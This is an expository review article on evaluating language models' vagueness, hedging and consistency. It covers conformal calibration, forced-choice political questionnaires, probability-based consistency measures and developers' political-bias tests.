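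Fewer errors don't always make an answer more useful. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of original and abstracted answers, language-model judges preferred the abstracted version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the abstracted version in only 3. Goren and colleagues suggest that in many of those 12 pairs the two versions were about equally correct, so removing detail did not improve accuracy. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because vagueness prevents fewer errors when a model already makes few.

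### Choosing a level to meet a target

*Conformal* methods use questions with known answers to pick a setting that keeps the error rate at a chosen level, which a threshold on stated confidence doesn't do. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes an earlier conformal method, conformal factuality, which scores each claim in an answer and removes those below a cutoff. Filtering is of little use for a one-claim answer, because removing the claim leaves nothing.

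Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, weaken the claim instead. A series of ever weaker claims corresponds to nested sets of possible worlds, each inside the next, with a refusal to answer as the limiting case. To build the series for a question, they:

1. sample 100 answers from a model and group those that mean the same;
2. start with the most common answer and gradually add the answers most similar to it, so if the first is "2020", then "2019" joins before "2016";
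3. have GPT-4o write, for each of these growing sets, a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

In their prompt's example, someone thinks the best footballer ever could be Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff. The weaker claim is that the best player comes from South America.

The remaining choice is how many of the 100 sampled answers a claim must cover. Call this number k. A larger k gives a vaguer claim that is usually more likely to be true. For each k, the method uses labelled questions to test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds a target ε, and it accepts only values of k for which the data reject that hypothesis. The resulting guarantee is

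P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted chance that the calibration data were misleading.

The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It holds on average across questions, so it doesn't show that any particular answer is likely to be true. The claims don't have to be perfectly nested, which matters because GPT-4o sometimes writes a "weaker" claim that doesn't follow from the stronger one.

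Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and on 4,289 questions that people had typed into Google. They used half of each set for calibration. On the other half, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA it was close to the lower limit, so the claims weren't much vaguer than the target required. When the researchers instead told the model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

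But the grader counts very vague answers as correct. It is instructed to accept "something" when the reference answer is "lion", and "somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A model that always gave such answers would meet any accuracy target. The researchers report that their method made a small model more accurate than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2% on SimpleQA, but this means little if the small model can get full credit for "somebody". They did not measure how much information the weaker claims kept.

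Their examples suggest that the loss can be severe. They trained a model on the rewritten claims and had it weaken claims from biographies. The model correctly left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. It sensibly weakened "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994" at the middle level, but to "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" at the highest. It eventually reduced the claim that a cricketer had played ten one-day internationals to the claim that the number "is a positive integer".

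### Is the vagueness in the right places?

A model could gain accuracy by being equally vague about everything, so Ellinger and Groh controlled for this. They trained four models to give dates and places at the finest level on which at least 16 of 20 sampled answers agreed. For comparison, they coarsened all of the original models' answers to a single level, such as the decade, choosing whichever level scored best on the test questions. In several settings the trained models still scored higher, so varying the level from answer to answer worked better there than using any single level.

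On three other sets of questions, all four models gave less specific answers more often when the original model had assigned its own answer a low probability. An evaluator could run a similar test on any model whose word probabilities are available. If the model's answers are equally vague whether or not it is confident, uncertainty doesn't explain the vagueness.

### Using a ladder in a consistency check

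An evaluator can compare answers against a series of successively weaker claims and find the most specific claim that all the answers support, as well as checking whether the answers conflict. The next table does this for three invented models that each answer three wordings of the question about the painter. The last column is the score G for the shared period.

| Answers | Any contradiction? | Finest period they share | G |
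|---|---|---|---|
| 1884, 1884, 1884 | No | 1884 | 0.54 |
| 1883, 1884, 1886 | Yes | The 1880s | 0.36 |
| The 19th century, three times | No | The 19th century | 0.18 |

Counting contradictions ranks the second model last, but the ladder ranks it above the third because its answers agree on more. Neither ranking requires the painter's real date of birth, so answers that agree can still be wrong. One stray "1912" would leave the second model's answers with no shared century, so when there are more answers, it makes sense to require agreement among most of them rather than all, as Ellinger and Groh do.

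The ladder measures how vague an answer is but not whether the vagueness was justified. A model that could name the year and one that knows only the decade are on the same rung if both say "in the 1880s". Telling them apart requires an estimate of each model's confidence. Sampling more answers doesn't help if they are all equally vague. Asking the model to state its confidence would let it excuse any vague answer by reporting a low number. Stated confidence is also imprecise. gpt-oss-120b rated a correct claim higher than an incorrect one about 74% of the time.

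Calibration avoids relying on stated confidence alone, but it needs known answers, and evaluators turn to consistency checks precisely when they don't have them. An evaluator could calibrate on questions with an answer key and apply the resulting setting to questions without one. Goren and colleagues tried a mild version of this, choosing thresholds on LongFact and using them on FActScore. The thresholds still reduced risk, but the trade-off was worse than on LongFact. For forecasts of distant events, nobody could check how well the setting had carried over.

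Some answers also have no obvious series of less specific versions. Dates and places have standard levels of detail, and "lowers the risk by about 15%" can become "lowers the risk" and then "doesn't raise the risk". "It may, for some people" weakens the commitment instead of the detail, so it has no clear place in such a series. Contested and speculative subjects are harder still. Goren and colleagues applied their method to a prediction of social media in 2035 and published the results without scores, since no agreed measure of risk or information exists for such a text. At a threshold of 95, the method reduced the whole forecast to one sentence: "Users will meet online, where they will interact with software systems created by technology."

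## Do forced choices restore what open-ended answers leave out?

Questions about values, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, rarely have a natural series of weaker answers, as a question about a date does with "1884" and "in the 1880s". Evaluators who want definite answers to such questions often use a *forced choice*, which requires the model to pick from a fixed set of answers. This format rules out hedging and produces answers that can contradict each other. But the answers don't reliably match what the same model writes in free text, and some models won't choose at all.

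### The case for fixed options

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models answer this test as 200,000 invented people. For each person, each model took the test once with the plain description and twice with an added political label, such as "right-authoritarian". This makes about 260 million answers (7 models × 200,000 people × 62 test items × 3 runs).

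They argue that fixed options make answers consistent and manageable to compare at this scale, while longer, open-ended answers would have required an impractical amount of computation. They concede that the format misses much of what a model might express in free text. To defend its validity, they cite earlier work in which models leaned the same way politically on several questionnaires. If those questionnaires also offered fixed options, as political tests usually do, the results can't show that models would lean the same way in free text.

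Fixed options also don't guarantee stable answers. Bernardelle and colleagues combined several measures of change into a score, where higher means more stable. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.925 when they reordered the options but 0.677 when they reworded the prompt, and the other two large models were also less stable under rewording. Models' answers still mostly differed in how widely they spread, so the format is better for comparing models than for establishing exactly where one model stands.

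### What models do when nobody makes them choose

Critics object that a forced choice creates positions the model would not otherwise take. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model choose. They argue that if a model doesn't take sides by default, the side it picks under pressure is a poor basis for conclusions about it.

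The researchers asked ten models for an opinion on each statement and listed the four options, but didn't tell the models to pick one. They counted an answer as valid only if it chose a single option. They then added one of four instructions. The mildest was to answer only with the label, and the next was that the model had to pick an option. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die. The models are long out of date, but they responded very differently.

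| Model | Valid answers with no instruction | Effect of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with all four |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with the plain instructions, but not with the threats |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Complied with the plain instructions, but not with the threats |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0 or 1 answer of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or no valid answers |

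Most of the invalid answers had some content. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of them and found that 95 stressed that the model can't hold an opinion. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. The test discards all of these, including the one-sided arguments, which show a leaning.

Forcing the models to choose did reveal inconsistency. The researchers reworded the opening question in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral 7B v0.1 gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

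These contradictions are hard to interpret. If a model gives two options almost equal probability, a trivial change of wording can switch its answer, so forcing a choice can turn ambivalence into inconsistency. The check also covered only two of the ten models, the ones that gave the most valid answers. Forcing a choice was least useful for GPT-4, where it was most needed, because GPT-4 avoided choosing so reliably that there were almost no answers to compare.

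### Picking a label and writing an essay

Röttger and colleagues also asked the same two models to write about each statement, for example in a blog post or an opinion piece, and told them to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing. Both formats therefore forced a position, so comparing them doesn't show what the models would have written if they had been free to stay neutral.

GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On a sample of 200 texts, its labels matched people's 99% of the time for Mistral and 100% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed with them under most of the writing prompts. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any statement. Random instability would probably have produced some changes each way, so the format itself seems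 to influence the answer. The results don't show whether the options encouraged agreement or the writing prompts encouraged disagreement, and neither format's answers are obviously the model's real position.

The essays contradicted each other somewhat less often than the multiple-choice answers did, on 10 statements for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5. The difference may come from a tendency to disagree rather than from firmer views. In the sample that people labelled, 79% of the texts disagreed with the statement, and a model that disagrees with nearly everything will seldom contradict itself when someone rewords a question. A negation check would detect this tendency, because the model would reject both a statement and its opposite.

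### A measure that uses probabilities

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, judged models' consistency more favourably. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including translations, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, on more than 300 topics ranging from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. Each answer is coded as supporting or opposing its topic, so a "yes" in favour of factory farming counts as opposing animal rights.

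Their measure compares the probabilities that a model gives to each option, not just the option it picks. For n versions of a question, with probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ, it finds the central distribution C that is closest to all of them on average. The inconsistency is the average distance from C:

D = (1/n) × Σ JS(C, Pᵢ).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

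JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q,

and KL(P, M) = Σ p log(p/m), summed over the options.

Suppose a model is certain of "supports" under one wording and "opposes" under another. C then gives each option a probability of one half, and the divergence from C is 0.216 for each wording, using natural logarithms. The published maximum for two options is 0.46, the square root of 0.216, so the reported scores appear to be square roots of the divergence.

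This measure handles ambivalence better than counting picks does. A model whose probability for "supports" falls from 51% to 49% changes its pick but scores only about 0.01. However, a model that always gives both options 50% scores 0, which counts as perfect consistency, much as a constant forecast of 0.5 passes a negation check. This could partly explain why models without fine-tuning scored as more consistent than fine-tuned ones, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

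On US topics in English, the large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. Consistency depended heavily on the subject. Llama 3's inconsistency across related questions was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Moore and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly found inconsistency in smaller models, so model size may partly explain why the results differ.

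Most of the models were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice. In the free-text version, the models responded to a prompt for arguments about a question, and Llama 3 then labelled the stance of each reply. Yi, a Chinese–English model, was 27% more consistent across related questions in multiple choice than in free text, and a Japanese model based on Llama 2 was 57% more consistent. The exception was Llama 2 itself, which was 20% less consistent in multiple choice.

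### What the "neutral" label does to the score

Those results depend on how the classifier labels text that takes no side. Moore and colleagues asked it which answer the passage was biased toward. If the only labels are "supports" and "opposes", the classifier has to assign a balanced essay to one of them, and it might choose a side just because that side gets an extra sentence. Adding a "neutral" label removes that problem but lets noncommittal text pass as consistent.

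Suppose a model writes a balanced essay on euthanasia for each of ten wordings of a question. The table shows three ways of scoring the same ten essays. The first row assumes that the classifier splits them evenly.

| Rule for balanced text | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier must choose a side | 5 support, 5 oppose | 0.46, the maximum inconsistency for two labels |
| "Neutral" counts as a position | 10 neutral | 0, perfectly consistent |
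| Neutral answers get a separate count | 10 neutral | No consistency score; the model took a side in 0% of answers |

The essays are equally noncommittal in every row, but the model looks as unstable as possible in one row and perfectly stable in another, and only the last row records what happened.

A neutral label also penalizes models that take a side only some of the time. The divergence treats the labels as unordered, so switching from "supports" to "neutral" counts as much as switching from "supports" to "opposes", even though a supportive essay and a balanced one need not contradict each other. A model could therefore improve its score by staying neutral every time.

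Moore and colleagues also let models abstain, with options such as "I don't know". Most models became slightly more consistent when inconsistency was measured as a share of the maximum possible score, but their raw scores did not change significantly. The apparent benefit of abstaining may therefore come from the higher maximum, which rises from about 0.46 with two labels to 0.56 with three. A raw inconsistency score of 0.20 is 43% of the maximum with two labels and 36% with three.

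The judges that assign the labels can disagree too. Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus agreed on stance with a median kappa of about 0.7, which is good but not perfect, and models that agree can still make the same mistakes. Röttger and colleagues checked their classifier against people, but only 5% of the texts in that sample were hedged or balanced, so the classifier's high accuracy is little evidence that it labels such texts correctly.

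### How developers score hedging and refusal

Newer evaluations have largely moved away from fixed options. The IssueBench benchmark (Röttger et al., 2026) uses realistic requests for writing help. According to Bernardelle and colleagues, its results show persistent biases that vary by political issue. AI developers now publish their own tests, which treat a definite opinion very differently than the Political Compass Test does.

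OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow slice of everyday use. Its alternative has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded from five political angles. A language model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
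- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier ones. Personal opinions were among the most common faults, and refusals were rare. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0.

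Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair approaches a topic from opposing political perspectives, for instance by asking for a defence of Democratic and then Republican healthcare policy. A grader rates whether the two replies are equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. Caveats and words such as "however" count as acknowledging opposing views, so this rating rewards some of the language that a hedge detector would flag.

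For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Caveats were a poor guide to even-handedness. Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of replies and Llama 4 in 31%, although their even-handedness scores were 30 points apart. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. (Developers have since replaced these models.)

The table shows how three replies to the statement "The rich are too highly taxed" would probably fare.

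| Reply | Political Compass Test | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I agree" | Valid | Fault: personal opinion | No credit for opposing views |
| A fair summary of both sides | Invalid | No fault | Credit for opposing views |
| "I can't discuss politics" | Invalid | Fault: refusal | Counts as a refusal |

None of these tests has a separate rating for generic answers, so two equally shallow replies could look even-handed, though Anthropic also asks the grader to consider whether replies are helpful. The verdict also depends on which model does the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 did to whether the two replies matched in substance and presentation. As with other prompted judges, an evaluator should test the grader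 on known cases first.

Even-handedness also differs from consistency. If a user asks a model for essays supporting opposite healthcare policies, good essays will contradict each other. A contradiction check would fail the model for following instructions, so evaluators should exclude requests to argue a given side from the check.

### Is a balanced answer an evasion?

One view is that a balanced answer to a value question is correct, so forcing a choice doesn't recover anything the open-ended answer left out. Anthropic wants its models to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. Röttger and colleagues likewise accept neutrality and ambivalence as valid positions, though the Political Compass Test excludes them.

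Whether a balanced reply is informative depends on the question. If the possible answers to "Should euthanasia be legal?" are "yes" and "no", a balanced reply rules out neither. If the user wants to know why people disagree about it, the same reply can rule out many possible answers. An evaluator therefore has to decide which question a typical user is asking before calling the reply evasive.

This view has limits, because balance is appropriate only where the disagreement is reasonable. A two-sided answer about whether murder is wrong would be a poor one. Someone has to decide which questions qualify, and Moore and colleagues relied largely on GPT-4 for this, with some human checks. Developers also have other reasons to prefer balance. Anthropic, for example, wants people across the political spectrum to see its model as fair. That is a sensible aim for a product, but it doesn't determine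 whether a particular question has a right answer.

Many disputes also mix values with facts. In the death penalty debate, for example, a model can stay neutral on whether the state should execute murderers and still report what the evidence supports on whether executions deter murder. Checking the factual parts separately would stop a model from omitting empirical claims because the moral question is disputed.

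Balanced answers can be specific or generic. "People disagree about euthanasia, and both sides make good points" could be said of almost any controversy. A better answer might explain that supporters appeal to a patient's right to decide, while opponents fear pressure on ill or disabled people. That description could be wrong, and a model could contradict it when the question is worded differently. An evaluator can therefore check whether the model describes each side consistently, without making it pick one.

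### Allowing a neutral answer but counting it

The simplest compromise is to offer a neutral option and report how often the model chooses it. The consistency score then covers only the questions on which the model chose a side. The rate of neutral answers shows how many questions the score leaves out, much as a coverage figure shows how many open-ended answers yielded a testable claim. The evaluator should also check whether the model still chooses the neutral option when the question is reworded.

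A numerical scale can serve the same purpose, and it restricts the output much as a numerical forecast does. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) kept the Political Compass statements but asked models to rate their agreement from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. They report that this generally gave less extreme responses than named options did. A scale can also reveal small shifts that four options would hide. But a rating of 0 could mean that both sides have merit, that the model lacks information or that it is declining to answer, so separate options for these reasons would be more useful.

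### Choosing among the model's own answers

Another compromise is to take the options from the model's own free text. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. Their prompt, much the same as in their 2023 study, has the model choose one of its own shortened answers or "don't know".

Having models choose from a short list of answers raised the average entailment between their answers to TruthfulQA's factual questions from 48.2% to 90.0% for GPT-4 and from 27.5% to 57.9% for Llama 3 70B. Much of the gain could be mechanical, because a short list leaves fewer ways for answers to differ.

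Raj and colleagues therefore also checked accuracy. They trained Llama 2 7B on answers that GPT-4 had produced by this method, and people judged 53.1% of the trained model's answers correct, compared with 49.9% before training. Ordinary training of the same kind reached 52.3%, so the method added less than one percentage point. They also included the dataset's correct answer among the options when they made the training data, which an evaluator without an answer key couldn't do.

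For value questions, the method is attractive because the model chooses between positions it has already expressed. But shortening its answers can misrepresent those positions. The only faithful two-word summary of a balanced essay on euthanasia is something like "it depends", and summarizing it as "yes" would create the commitment that critics of forced choices object to. Keeping the long answers avoids this but lowers consistency. In one comparison, models trained on data from long options had an entailment score of 25.3%, compared with 30.5% for short ones. The evidence comes from factual questions, so the method's value for contested ones is unknown.

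### Asking what would make the answer false

An evaluator can seek a commitment without supplying options by asking the model a follow-up question about what finding would show its answer to be false. An answer that no finding could contradict has no content by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure.

The reply can also feed into a consistency check:

1. The model answers in free text, for instance "Moderate coffee drinking is good for the heart."
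2. The evaluator asks what finding would make this false. The model might name a higher rate of heart attacks caused by moderate coffee drinking.
3. A judge checks whether that finding really conflicts with the original answer.
4. In a new conversation, the evaluator asks whether moderate coffee drinking causes a higher rate of heart attacks. A "yes" contradicts the first answer.

The third step matters because a model might make up a commitment just to answer the follow-up. If the original answer was "It may, for some people", a finding of no average benefit wouldn't contradict it, so the evaluator should record the follow-up as a new claim. The model could also give another vague reply, such as "new evidence might change the picture", so the evaluator could report the share of answers for which it names a conflicting finding as a separate result.

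The case for this method is mostly theoretical. The closest evidence comes from a study of debate, which is a much stronger intervention than a question. Rennard and colleagues had two copies of a model debate each statement and asked another copy to rate its agreement with the statement before and after the debate. The average rating moved by 0.28 to 8.82 points, depending on the model and language. In 13 of the 14 combinations they tested, the debate moved ratings more than rewording the question did.

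Further conversation can therefore change a model's position as well as clarify it. A neutral question may have much less effect than a debate, but asking only "Are you sure?" changed some judges' verdicts on hedging. An evaluator should ask the follow-up once, without arguing, and still score the original answer.

A pure value judgment needs a different question, because there may be no finding that could refute it. The evaluator could ask which laws or policies the answer would count against. If the answer favours legal euthanasia, the model should be able to name a ban on euthanasia. The model can also reply that a neutral answer counts against none, which makes the neutrality explicit.
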